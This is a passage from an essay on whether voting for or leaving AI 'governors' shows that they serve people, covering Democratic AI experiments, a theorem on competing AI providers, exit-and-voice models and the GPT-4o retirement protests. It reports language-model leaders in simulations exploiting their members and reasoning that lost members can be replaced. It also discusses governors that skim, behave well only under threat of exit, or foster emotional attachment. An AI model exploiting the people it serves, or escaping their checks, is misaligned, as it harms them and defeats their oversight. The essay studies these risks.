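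probability of voting for governor A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

Here R is the sum, over the ten rounds, of a player's payout divided by that player's coins for the round. A player with four coins a round who received four more coins in total under A than under B would vote for A about 80% of the time. A player with ten coins a round would have to receive ten more in total under A to vote for it as often.

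The third step was to train another neural network with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial and error to raise a score. In each round, the network received the number of coins the players had and the number they had paid in, and it set their shares of the pool. Its score was the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten every other blend of the three simple rules in a simulated tournament. Training took about ten million simulated games, half of them under the liberal egalitarian rule.

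Finally, the researchers held elections among new human players. They could then add the new data to the old, improve the simulated players and train the governor again.

The governor that this process produced was broadly liberal egalitarian, except that it returned almost nothing to players who paid in less than about half of their coins. Nobody programmed this penalty. The system learned it because it won votes, and voters' support for it resembles the choice of the Erfurt students who moved to the group where members punished free riders. Tacchetti and colleagues add that when all players had ten coins, the governor over-rewarded generous payments, presumably so that people would learn more quickly that paying in was worthwhile.

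### How people voted

Each group of four first played ten rounds with equal shares and no governor. The group then played ten rounds under the AI governor and ten under a rival, with the same numbers of coins. The experimenters varied which governor came first. The players then voted, and the governor they chose ran four more rounds.

The more generous players could not sort themselves under the AI governor, because nobody could choose whom they played with and everyone tried both governors before voting. The players also knew the governors only as A and B, so their feelings about machines could not affect the vote.

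| Rival | AI governor's share, all groups | Most unequal groups (10, 2, 2, 2) | Equal groups (10 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 56.8% | 70.7% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 43.5% | 64.5% |
| AI trained on rational players | 57.2% | 55.4% | 47.9% |

The rival in the last row was trained the same way, but with a different kind of simulated player. Instead of imitating people, these players adjusted their payments to earn as much as possible. In unequal groups this governor paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. The other governor had evidently learned something from the data on real people that this one did not learn from simulated rational players. In equal groups the two governors behaved almost identically,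 and the vote was close to even.

Koster and colleagues also tested the AI governor against human ones. They trained 61 former players as governors for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In groups with one ten-coin player and three four-coin players, 62.4% of the 244 new players preferred the AI. The human governors responded less than the AI to what people contributed. They were more lenient with the rich player and gave too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had. The researchers delayed the AI's decisions to match human reaction times so that it couldn't win by being faster. However, the humans had practised on only a few simulated games, so more practice might have narrowed the gap.

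Luck can still affect the vote. To train their own system, Balaguer and colleagues had each group play two games under the same governor and then vote for the game they preferred. The games differed only because people happened to play differently. The researchers used this variation deliberately, so that their system could improve by learning what made one game more popular than the other, without a rival rule to train against. But the same variation means that players may vote for a governor because the other players happened to be cooperative. Such accidents average out over hundreds of groups, but the vote of a single group of four is weak evidence.

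This system started out dividing the fund at random. After seven rounds of training, with 1,656 participants, it had settled on a rule much like that of Democratic AI, including the harsh treatment of people who paid in little. It needed about a quarter as many games. Two different training methods led to similar rules, which suggests that the rules reflect what these voters wanted and not just which rivals the researchers picked. Both projects used the same game and came from the same company, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

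### Narrow majorities

The AI governor won 951 of 1,744 votes (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. (The breakdown by endowment in Koster and colleagues' preprint adds up to 1,768 votes, which would make the share 53.8%.) Balaguer and colleagues' later system won 54.3% against the same rule, a lead just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This is a weak mandate, since nearly half of the voters preferred a rule that fits in one sentence. It is stronger as evidence, because we should expect a close vote between two good governors. In the simulated tournament, even the winning liberal egalitarian rule took only about 53% of the votes against the libertarian one. A narrow win over a strong rival may therefore be better evidence about the governor than the 66.2% it won against equal shares, a rule under which contributions usually collapse.

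The AI governor also did worse in the most unequal groups than its overall share suggests, losing to the liberal egalitarian rule by 210 votes to 162. When Koster and colleagues combined these groups with the next most unequal ones, the AI governor's share was 47.4%, which they interpret as no reliable difference. Even on that interpretation, the AI's overall record is no reason to choose it for a very unequal group.

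Koster and colleagues describe Democratic AI as a way to discover rules that people might like. They do not claim that winning entitles an AI system to govern, and they would leave the decision to adopt a rule to elected representatives.

### Outvoted minorities

The other three players can always outvote the player with ten coins. Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, as elections can. They argue that the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real economies. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the governor's objective, much as countries write them into law.

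The failure of the governor trained on rational players shows that the rich player's protection in practice came from being able to withhold money that the others needed. In the most unequal groups, this player held ten of the sixteen coins. A governor that took too much from the rich player soon had little left to hand out, and it lost the votes of the majority too.

A poor minority has no such protection. Suppose three players have ten coins each and the fourth has two. If everyone pays in everything, the pool comes to 51.2 coins, and equal shares give each player 12.8. A governor that paid the fourth player nothing could give the others about 17 each. If the fourth player then stopped paying in, the pool would shrink only to 48 coins, and the other three would still get 16 each. The group would therefore vote for this governor over equal sharing by three to one. Koster and colleagues never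 tested a group like this, since in all of their unequal groups the player who differed from the rest was the richest.

Somin would answer that the fourth player should be free to leave. Under majority rule, people with unusual preferences may spend their lives under policies they dislike, whereas people who vote with their feet can look for a place that suits them better. Letting people choose among several governors has this advantage over holding one election for everybody. Somin grants that many people may never find a perfect match. The poorest players could do especially badly if every governor set its terms to attract the richest.

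Tacchetti and colleagues object more broadly that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, without deliberation, institutions or representatives. Deliberation matters especially to minorities, who can't outvote the majority but can win people over with a good argument. The researchers hope that AI systems able to work with ordinary language will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting. They also warn that participants who know their behaviour will train a governor may change it to influence the result, and their choices would then no longer accurately reflect what they want.

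### Choosing one provider out of several

Democratic AI trains a single governor to please its voters. Commercial AI systems come from competing companies with their own interests, so it is less obvious that the system people choose will serve them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that it will under certain conditions, even if none of the companies shares the user's goals.

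In the best-AI selection game, each provider first commits to how its system will behave, as a company does when it releases a fixed model. The user then works out how much she would gain on average from each system and uses only the best one. The providers she turns down still have a stake in what she does. A drug company, for example, gains or loses from a doctor's prescriptions whichever system she uses.

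The result depends on a condition that connects the providers' interests to the user's. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the values to the k providers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

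Some weighted average of the providers' interests must match the user's interests to within an error ε. This is called the convex-hull condition because the set of all such averages is the convex hull. It can hold even if every provider is badly biased, as long as the biases cancel out.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with drug companies that offer medical AI systems. Suppose two companies each sell one drug, and half of the patients need each drug. The values in the table are invented.

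| Drug the patient needs | Drug prescribed | Value to doctor | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each company wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug to every patient. But in every row the average of the two companies' values equals the doctor's value, so the condition holds with weights of one half and no error.

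If both systems always recommend their own company's drug, the doctor learns nothing and gets 0.5 on average. Suppose she picks company 1's system and follows it. Company 1 then gets 0.8 on average and company 2 gets 0.2. Company 2 can do better by making its system honest. The doctor would switch to it and get 0.7, and company 2 would also get 0.7. Company 2 might first try a system that is honest only some of the time, but then company 1 could win the doctor back with a slightly more honest one. This competition can end only when the doctor has an honest system.

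The general proof uses the same reasoning. Suppose the providers are in an equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its system alone, and the user is doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned provider. Any provider could win her by offering what the aligned one would offer. Since none does, each must prefer things as they are, so the present situation must also be better by the weighted average of their interests. That average nearly matches the user's interests, so she can't be doing much worse after all. Collina and colleagues conclude that in every equilibrium the user gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε.

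The chosen provider in this story acts aligned, but its aims are not. If company 2 left the market, company 1 could go back to recommending its own drug every time. Someone who judges governors by their rules and actions can still call the chosen one aligned, but only while it has a suitable competitor.

The condition also fails when providers share a bias. If two governors each skim a tenth of the fund for their operators, they take the money from their members rather than from each other. No weighted average of the operators' interests then cancels the skimming, so the theorem guarantees little, although members might still force the governors to take less by threatening to leave.

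To test whether biases cancel in practice, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films and compared its ratings with average human ones. The best weighted average had an error about 71% smaller than that of the best single version. The reduction was about 52% on a set of ethical scenarios, but a language model had also produced the "human" judgements there. Opinion-poll answers from real people showed a similar pattern. These results make the condition more plausible, but they concern average errors, while the condition limits the largest error. A plain average of the film ratings also did worse than the best single version, so having many biases isn't enough to make them cancel.

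Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for markets of up to six simulated providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and going from one provider to two usually helped her considerably. The simulations involved no people, so they don't test whether real users would choose well.

The argument explicitly assumes that the providers find the equilibrium of a very complicated game and stick to the systems they committed to, which rules out a governor that changes its terms once people have joined. It also assumes only one user, or many users who all want the same thing. The four players in Democratic AI wanted different things, since a rule that paid the rich player more left less for the others.

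The most demanding assumption is that the user can work out what each system is worth to her across all the situations she might face. In Democratic AI, players spent ten rounds under each governor in a game where they could see every payment. A doctor would have to know how often each system recommends the wrong drug. If she can't tell an honest system from a biased one, honesty won't help company 2 win her over, so the company has no reason to make its system honest.

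## The view that leaving is a check on governors, and how lock-in weakens it

Someone who can't work out which of ten AI governors is best may still notice when their own starts taking a bigger cut. On the view that choice disciplines governors, this can give a governor a reason to treat its members decently, as long as they are free to leave and it loses something when they do. That holds even if nobody ever finds out which governor is best. Two governors that both skim might still keep each other's cuts small. We couldn't tell from the number of people in each fund which governor was better, but everyone would be better off for having the choice.

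### Governors that can lose members

Tiebout's article is best known for the idea that people reveal what they want by moving, but it also suggests that competition between communities can discipline city managers. It assumes that communities keep their costs to a minimum, either because their managers are efficient or because other communities compete with them. A footnote adds that a city manager who can't keep taxes as low as those of similar towns "will find himself out of a job". City managers may be under more pressure than the managers of private firms, because people dislike paying taxes and can easily look up what other towns charge.

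This pressure would affect an AI governor only if its members could see how other groups were doing. The Erfurt players saw the earnings in both institutions after every round, but customers of a commercial AI system may see only their own results.

*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) describes a puzzle in research on real towns. Areas with many small municipalities seem to provide public services more efficiently than areas with one consolidated government, as Tiebout's theory suggests. Yet most residents know very little about what towns offer, so it is hard to see how their decisions could make towns compete.

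Both findings could be true if officials worry about the few people who pay attention. If 5% of residents would leave over a tax increase, the prospect of losing them may be enough to prevent the increase, which also protects the other 95%. Disciplining officials therefore takes far fewer informed people than measuring how well they govern. If the other 95% stay without knowing anything about the alternatives, their staying isn't evidence that the town is well run.

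Hirschman worried that when the people who care most about quality leave an organisation, those who remain lose their best advocates. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which lost customers to trucks without improving. The government covered its losses, so the departures did too little harm to force it to change, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained the loudest. Public schools can decline in the same way when the most demanding parents move their children to private schools.

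Suppose that only two of the eleven people in fund A check the governor's sums. If they discover that it is skimming money and leave, the governor keeps the nine members who never check. Those nine would have been better off if the two had stayed and told everyone. And if the governor's operator earns most of its money elsewhere, it may care as little about losing two members as the railway did about losing customers.

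Hirschman saw a use for people who are slow to react. If all of a firm's customers left at the first sign of trouble, it would collapse before it could correct its mistake. It does better when some customers leave quickly, which warns it of the problem, while enough others stay to give it the time and money to respond. But people who are slow to react also give a dishonest governor time.

The threat to leave is also weaker when leaving is difficult. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as a burdensome choice that an organisation's leaders can prevent with the right policy. Voice, which in this model means taking part in setting the policy, is also burdensome, but it gives members a share of the surplus from keeping everyone together. Without voice, leaders have little reason to offer members more than it takes to keep them. A governor could then keep all its members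 while leaving them barely better off than if they moved, after accounting for the burden of moving.

### What one departure costs a governor

How much a governor loses when one member leaves depends on how many remain. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues use this to work out how large a group can become before the threat of leaving stops protecting its members.

In their model, a group loses 1 per round to running itself, split equally among all members, including the leader. Each person in a group of m therefore loses 1/m, while someone alone loses the full 1. Members other than the leader lose another 0.6 a round because they no longer control their own decisions. The leader can also exploit any of them, taking 0.4 a round from that person.

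If the leader is honest, joining is worthwhile when the saving on the shared cost makes up for the loss of control:

1 − 1/m ≥ 0.6

If members aren't exploited, joining a group is better than staying alone only when the group has at least three members. A member of a group of three saves about 0.67 a round and gives up 0.6. In a group of seven the saving rises to about 0.86, so larger groups are more attractive. But an exploited member does worse than someone alone in a group of any size. Loss of control and exploitation together lower the member's payoff by 1 a round, as much as independence does, and the member still bears a share of the group's burden.

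When one member leaves a group of m, the leader's share of the cost rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)). This is 0.167 a round in a group of three, 0.024 in a group of seven, and about 0.001 in a group of thirty. As a group grows, people have more reason to join because the average saving rises, but the leader has less reason to behave well because the leader's loss from one more departure shrinks quickly.

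Members can leave only at the end of a term of L rounds. After each round the game continues with probability 0.99, so a payoff s rounds in the future is worth 0.99^s of its face value. If a leader exploits one member for a whole term, the expected gain is

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(L−1)) = 0.4 × (1 − 0.99^L) ÷ 0.01

At the end of the term, the member has noticed and leaves with probability α, and nobody takes the vacant place. The leader then pays a larger share of the cost for as long as the game lasts. The expected loss is

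α × 0.99^L × 1/(m(m − 1)) ÷ 0.01

The leader has a reason to behave well if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Writing D(m) for the cost of one departure per round, d for the gain from exploiting one member and δ for the probability that the game continues, the condition is

α × δ^L × D(m) ≥ d × (1 − δ^L)

Suppose a term lasts five rounds and every exploited member leaves (α = 1). A leader gains 1.96 by exploiting one member for a term. When that member leaves, the leader loses 2.26 in a group of seven, but only 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of leaving therefore deters exploitation in groups of up to seven. Since groups smaller than three aren't worth joining, viable groups have three to seven people, and thirty people would have to split into at least five groups.

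Longer terms make exploitation more profitable and postpone the punishment.

| Rounds in a term | Gain from exploiting one member for a term | Largest group in which leaving deters this | Viable sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 10 | 3.82 | 5 | 3 to 5 |
| 20 | 7.28 | 3 | 3 only |
| 40 | 13.24 | 2 | none |

With terms of forty rounds, the leader of a group of three loses 11.15 if a member leaves, less than the 13.24 to be gained. Leaving would still deter the leader of a group of two, but such a group saves its one ordinary member only 0.5 a round, so it isn't worth joining. The longer wait alone therefore leaves no viable group size, even though the members are as vigilant as before.

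A lower α, the chance that a member notices the exploitation and then leaves, has a similar effect. Poor information and reluctance to leave both reduce α. With five-round terms, the largest accountable group has five members if half of the exploited members leave and four if a quarter do. If fewer than about one in eight leave, no viable size remains.

In this model, the check on a leader weakens as the leader attracts more members. A leader with twenty followers may be honest, but fear of losing one of them won't be the reason. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that collective departures, reputation, audits or legal penalties could keep the leaders of larger groups honest.

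The result also depends on how leaders benefit from having members. Here, a departure only slightly raises the leader's share of a fixed bill. A company that charged each member a subscription would lose the same amount per departure however many members it had. If a constant fee replaces D(m) in the condition, about 0.02 a round would be enough to deter exploitation with five-round terms, and about 0.2 with forty-round terms. So a large commercial governor might still have an incentive to keep each customer, provided customers can leave fairly soon.

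### Leaders who expected replacements

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also had language models play this game. They ran it ten times with thirty agents, all controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Each run lasted twenty terms of five rounds. Half the runs started with one randomly chosen agent leading everyone else, and the other half with all agents on their own and free to volunteer as leaders.

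Exploited members always noticed, and the rules forced them to leave at the end of the term. They could then join another group, stay alone or volunteer to lead. They couldn't immediately rejoin the same leader, but they usually could later. Agents knew the size of every group, but they knew how a leader treated people only from their own experience.

Exit was thus as certain as it could be, but it still protected members poorly. In the runs that began with a single leader, leaders exploited members in 52.9% of the rounds that members spent in groups after the first term, and took 104.4% of the total gains from forming groups. In the runs that began with independent agents, these figures were 42.2% and 91.9%. A share of the gains above 100% means that the members as a whole would have been better off alone.

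The groups never became stable. In 117 of the 200 terms, at least two groups had between three and seven members, but some groups grew to fourteen before breaking up, and members kept moving between leaders.

The condition derived above assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In the simulations, though, new members arrived and former ones came back, and some leaders wrote in their explanations that they expected this. If a leader in a group of three could fill the vacancy after one five-round term, the leader would still gain 1.96 by exploiting a member but would lose only 0.78 from the departure. The threat of leaving would then deter exploitation only in groups of two, which nobody has reason to join.

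This reasoning was more common in a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. The researchers showed Sol 1,988 situations that Luna leaders had faced and asked for its decision, without letting it affect the runs. Sol started exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In the 440 situations where Sol did this and Luna didn't, Sol's explanations were mostly about members coming and going, while Luna's were about the higher costs that follow a departure. Such explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions, but they raise the possibility that a more capable governor would be harder to discipline because it would see that it could replace the people it drove away.

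Every agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, so the runs don't show how often an AI governor would exploit people if its developers had asked it to serve them. The governed were also AI agents, and they couldn't warn each other about bad leaders, as people surely would. Such warnings would have made it harder for a bad leader to replace the members it lost. The rules forced exploited members to leave, so the runs also don't show how many would have left by choice. Among people, that number may be much lower.

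### What keeps people in place

The simplest reason to stay is the cost of moving. The skimming governor described earlier leaves its members 28.8 tokens a round, while a governor that takes no cut leaves them 32. If moving is free, a member who knows this can gain 3.2 tokens a round by switching. If moving costs 30 tokens, switching pays only when at least ten rounds remain. In the last nine rounds, the governor can therefore keep skimming without losing members who weigh the cost of moving against the gain.

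Tiebout gives the example of lifeguards who organise and win higher wages. Taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who don't care about the beach must decide whether the tax they would save elsewhere is worth the cost of moving. Some will stay and pay for lifeguards they don't want. Tiebout argues that the higher the cost of moving, the further public spending will be from what people would ideally have.

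Switching software is hard largely because of what a person has to leave behind. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites Chen and Hitt (2002), who found that switching costs varied widely among online stockbrokers, and Engels (2016), who argued that people who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a service raises its prices or gets worse. An AI governor would probably accumulate similar advantages. After a year it might hold a group's records and know its habits, while a rival would start with neither. The members' loyalty would then partly be a reasonable response to better service, but the governor could also use its advantage to take a larger cut.

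A group can also hold its members simply by being large. In the model with shared costs, suppose the leader of a group of nine charges each of the other eight an extra 0.2 a round, while an honest leader elsewhere has only one follower. Leaving aside the loss of control, which is the same in both groups, a member of the large group pays 0.31 (1/9 + 0.2). A member who moved alone would make the small group a group of three and pay 0.33, so nobody gains by leaving first. If all eight moved together, they would each pay 0.10.

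A newcomer would also choose the large group, because they would lose 0.30 there and 0.33 in the small one. So the dishonest leader would keep eight people and attract a ninth, and all nine would have chosen sensibly. Economists call this tipping. Once one group is far enough ahead, each person who joins makes it more attractive to the next, and a lead that began by accident can become permanent.

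The public goods game has no such advantage of size, because a player earns as much in a fully cooperative pair as in a group of twelve, but a player does need at least one partner to gain from cooperation. In the 2006 experiment, a lone member of an institution earned 40 tokens a round, while members of a fully cooperative group earned 52. Suppose one institution has emptied and the other acquires a governor that takes 10 tokens a round from everybody. Its members would keep 42, which is still more than the first person to leave would get. Two people who left together and trusted each other could each earn 52 immediately. But the players in that experiment chose at the same time and couldn't talk, so neither could count on the other to come.

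The deserted institution might have had good rules. If members left because of a few unlucky rounds, it would look as unpopular at the end as one whose members left because of bad rules. A company would probably also close a governor that nobody used, and then people couldn't go back to it.

### Attachment and the protests over GPT-4o

People may also stay with an AI system because they have become attached to it. A well-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in May 2024. GPT-4o answered individual users and didn't govern a group, so the comparison is loose, but the case shows how strongly people can resist leaving an AI system when a newer one is available.

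GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The company withdrew it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time after about two weeks' notice.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model and about 13% described relying on it for work, with some doing both. Some users had named their version. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", meaning that the companion could not survive a change of model even though ChatGPT was still there.

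Lai uses Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why these users protested instead of leaving. They could have opened an account with another company, but they would have lost what they wanted to keep, and many had built their work around ChatGPT. Voice was their only remaining option, and Lai found few stories of people moving to another service.

Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, covering August 2025 to March 2026, shows a similar pattern. Wu sorted the posts with the help of a language model. Only 2.3% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement.

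Both collections consist of posts with the #keep4o hashtag, which anyone who moved happily to GPT-5 or to a competitor had little reason to use. The posts therefore show how people who objected explained themselves, but not how common attachment was among ChatGPT's users. A fairly small number of accounts also wrote most of the posts (Lai's came from 381 accounts, and Wu's averaged about ten per account).

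Observers have disagreed about whether the protesters were judging the model or mourning it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A governor with that effect would face little discipline, because its members would be reluctant to leave even after noticing that it treated them badly. This attachment corresponds to a lower α in the model above.

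Some users protested for reasons other than grief. Some had lost a tool their business depended on, and others objected to having no say. In Lai's collection, 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Users who objected to having no say might have protested even if they had only liked the model, because OpenAI had taken the decision away from them.

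People are also likely to complain more when they have few alternatives. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) develops a model in which customers are more likely to complain in markets with few competitors, and tests it with tweets to major American airlines. If the same is true of AI systems, a governor whose members complain a lot may be one that they can't easily leave, while a worse governor in a competitive market may lose its members without hearing many complaints.

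By contrast, when OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. The company said it had brought GPT-4o back because some paying customers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth, and that it had since improved the newer models in these respects.

Neither GPT-4o's early dominance nor its later 0.1% share is good evidence of how well it served people, because many users probably never compared it with other models. For 451 days, people got GPT-4o unless they chose something else. By the time its share was 0.1%, it had stopped being the default six months earlier, and anyone who wanted it had to select it.

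A small group remained attached to GPT-4o. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a campaign to save the model that was still going in October 2026. One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that people could run it without the company. This would in effect have let users leave OpenAI and take the model with them.

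In November 2026, OpenAI announced the retirement of another model, GPT-5.6. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that the model's fans called the change painful and said its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. GPT-5.6 belonged to the generation that had displaced GPT-4o. Each replacement may have been worse for some people. But if users object whenever a company withdraws a model they are used to, their objections are weak evidence that the model was especially good.

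There is also some reason to doubt that people were attached to GPT-4o only for its good qualities. Wu recounts that OpenAI reversed an update to the model in April 2025 because it had made the answers too flattering. A person may grow fond of an AI system because it helps them or because it praises them, and it is hard for an observer to tell which.

### Reading a large and stable membership

Suppose a governor still has nine-tenths of its members after a year. If leaving is easy, perhaps 90% of aligned governors would keep that many, but only 30% of misaligned ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so an observer who began at 50% should now be 75% confident that the governor is aligned. If leaving is hard, 85% of misaligned governors might keep that many. The same retention then gives a ratio of about 1.06, and the observer should be only 51% confident. Having more members doesn't strengthen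 the evidence if they can't leave.

Even when leaving is easy, a governor with a stable membership may be aligned, or it may be behaving well only because its members would otherwise leave. If the threat of leaving keeps a governor in check, few members will actually leave. High turnover doesn't prove that the threat is working either. In the GPT-6 Luna runs, members left all the time, and their leaders went on exploiting about half of those who remained or replaced them.

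If leaving became harder, for example because terms grew from five rounds to forty, an aligned governor would go on as before, but one that had behaved well only because its members could leave would start to exploit them. Its membership would still not fall for the first forty rounds.

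## The view that a governor can be chosen without being aligned

People who are free to choose a governor and to leave it can still end up with one that serves them badly. They may misjudge what its rules will do or fail to notice what it takes from them. Its developers may also have trained it to be chosen, which can make it more appealing without making it more useful. Experiments give some support to each possibility. Even people who avoided these mistakes could choose a misaligned governor if it harmed others or had changed what they wanted.

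Each of these problems raises the rate at which misaligned governors win, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. If misaligned governors win more often than aligned ones, the ratio falls below 1, and a governor's popularity becomes evidence against its alignment.

### Voting against the better rules

In one of the experiments described earlier, most players voted against a rule that would have made them richer. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018), who designed the experiment, argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that voters see what they will lose under a new rule but underestimate how much it will change other people's behaviour.

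The players met in pairs, and each could cooperate or cheat. The proposed rule taxed cooperation by 1 point and cheating by 4.

| What the two players do | You earn without the taxes | You earn with the taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other cheats | 3 | 2 |
| You cheat, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both cheat | 5 | 1 |

The taxes leave two sensible players better off, even though they lower every payoff, as the last column shows. Without the taxes, cheating scores 2 points more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so both players cheat and get 5 each. With them, cooperating scores 1 point more, again whatever the other player does, so both cooperate and get 8 each.

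A voter who misses this can calculate correctly and still vote the wrong way. Suppose she plans to cooperate if the taxes pass and believes that her partner will cooperate with probability q. She expects to earn 2 + 6q. Without the taxes she plans to cheat, and if she believes that her partner will cooperate with probability r, she expects 5 + 6r. She should therefore vote for the taxes only if

q > 0.5 + r

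If she expects everybody to cheat without the taxes, she has to expect more than half of people to cooperate once the taxes are in place. If she thinks 40% would cooperate anyway, she has to expect the taxes to raise that to more than 90%.

Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, offered a similar choice in an experiment with 1,104 people in Valencia. Participants played five rounds without the taxes and then voted. One randomly chosen player's vote decided the rules for the next five rounds. Everybody then voted again and played one last round. In the first vote, 72.5% rejected the taxes. The share was lower, at 53%, in the comparable version of the original experiment, perhaps because Dal Bó and his co-authors recruited their players at Brown and Berkeley, two highly selective American universities.

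The participants also said how much cooperation they expected under each set of rules. About 78% expected more cooperation without the taxes than there was, even after five rounds of experience, and just over half expected less cooperation with the taxes than there was. Across the main versions of the experiment, nearly two-thirds of those who voted for the worse rules made both mistakes. A general reluctance to change explains little of this, because when another group started under a better set of rules, 61% voted to switch to the worse one.

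Ghidoni and colleagues then made the better rules more popular by adding a prize for anyone who cooperated while their partner cheated, and a matching penalty for the cheat. A lone cooperator now earned 7 points instead of 2. The prize would rarely be awarded under these rules, and two players who both cooperated earned exactly what they would have earned with the taxes alone. Support for the better rules still rose from 27.5% to 41.7%. A version with no taxes and a larger prize, which gave a lone cooperator 11 points, won 70% of the votes.

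In this experiment the promise was honest and the rules were good for everybody. But a governor could also attract members by offering generous terms for very rare situations while taking a cut in everyday ones. A voter who compared the terms the way these participants did could easily prefer it to a plainer, better rival.

The usual reply is that people learn. There is good evidence for this, although five rounds were not enough. In the two versions with taxes, votes for the worse rules fell by 13 to 18 percentage points between the first vote and the second, though most participants still opposed the plain taxes. But in the original experiment, 90% of the groups that voted before every round eventually adopted the taxes.

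People also learned mostly about the rules they had just played under. Among those who had voted for the worse rules, those who got the better rules anyway raised their estimate of cooperation under the better rules by about 15 points, while those who stayed with the worse rules lowered their estimate of cooperation under the worse rules by about 10. Neither group changed its estimate for the other rules much. A member who stays in fund A may therefore learn that A is disappointing without learning that B is any better. The Erfurt students avoided this problem because they saw the results of both institutions after every round.

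### A pay cut that workers accepted

To learn from experience, people have to notice what is happening to them. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, with 382 people who already played the video game Minecraft. Each worker had ten minutes for each of three attempts to craft an iron pickaxe. After every attempt, a manager rated the worker as a beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

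The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of four managers. The human managers had been among the best at the task in an earlier phase. One AI manager followed rules about how quickly a worker progressed towards the pickaxe. The other was a decision tree trained on crowdworkers' ratings of videos of people playing.

| Who did the rating | Beginner / intermediate / advanced | Average pay per attempt |
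|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% / 32% / 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager advised by the rule-based AI | 17% / 52% / 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% / 88% / 1% | 18 cents |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% / 52% / 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, mostly because it almost never rated anyone as advanced. Its workers considered their treatment just as fair, and their motivation did not reliably drop. The decision tree paid about 60% less, and its workers found their treatment less fair and lost some motivation.

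Workers with human managers felt worse treated when their manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves. This link was weaker under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine, and they warn of "silent exploitation". If they are right, an AI governor could take more from its members than a human governor could before anyone objected.

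Another, less alarming interpretation of the ratings is that many workers may have felt fairly treated because they got the rating they expected. Before starting, 61% of the workers rated themselves as intermediate and 31% as advanced, and the rule-based AI gave most workers the middle rating that most of them had given themselves. At the same pay rates, the workers' own ratings would have earned them about 28 cents an attempt. The human managers' ratings earned them slightly more than that and the AI's about a third less, but the loss under the AI fell mainly on workers who thought themselves advanced.

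None of these workers chose their manager. They could not talk to each other, and nobody told them what other managers paid. The study therefore shows that people can accept a large loss when they have nothing to compare it with, as is the case for anyone who has known only one governor. It doesn't show that they would choose a manager who paid 18 cents over one who paid 29.

Disclosure is an obvious remedy, and here there is good reason to expect it to work. The Erfurt students moved once they could see that people in the other group were earning more. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why information should also improve the governors themselves. In its model two candidates compete for voters who understand policy to different degrees, and the quality of the policy they end up offering is

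R = Y × B^ε

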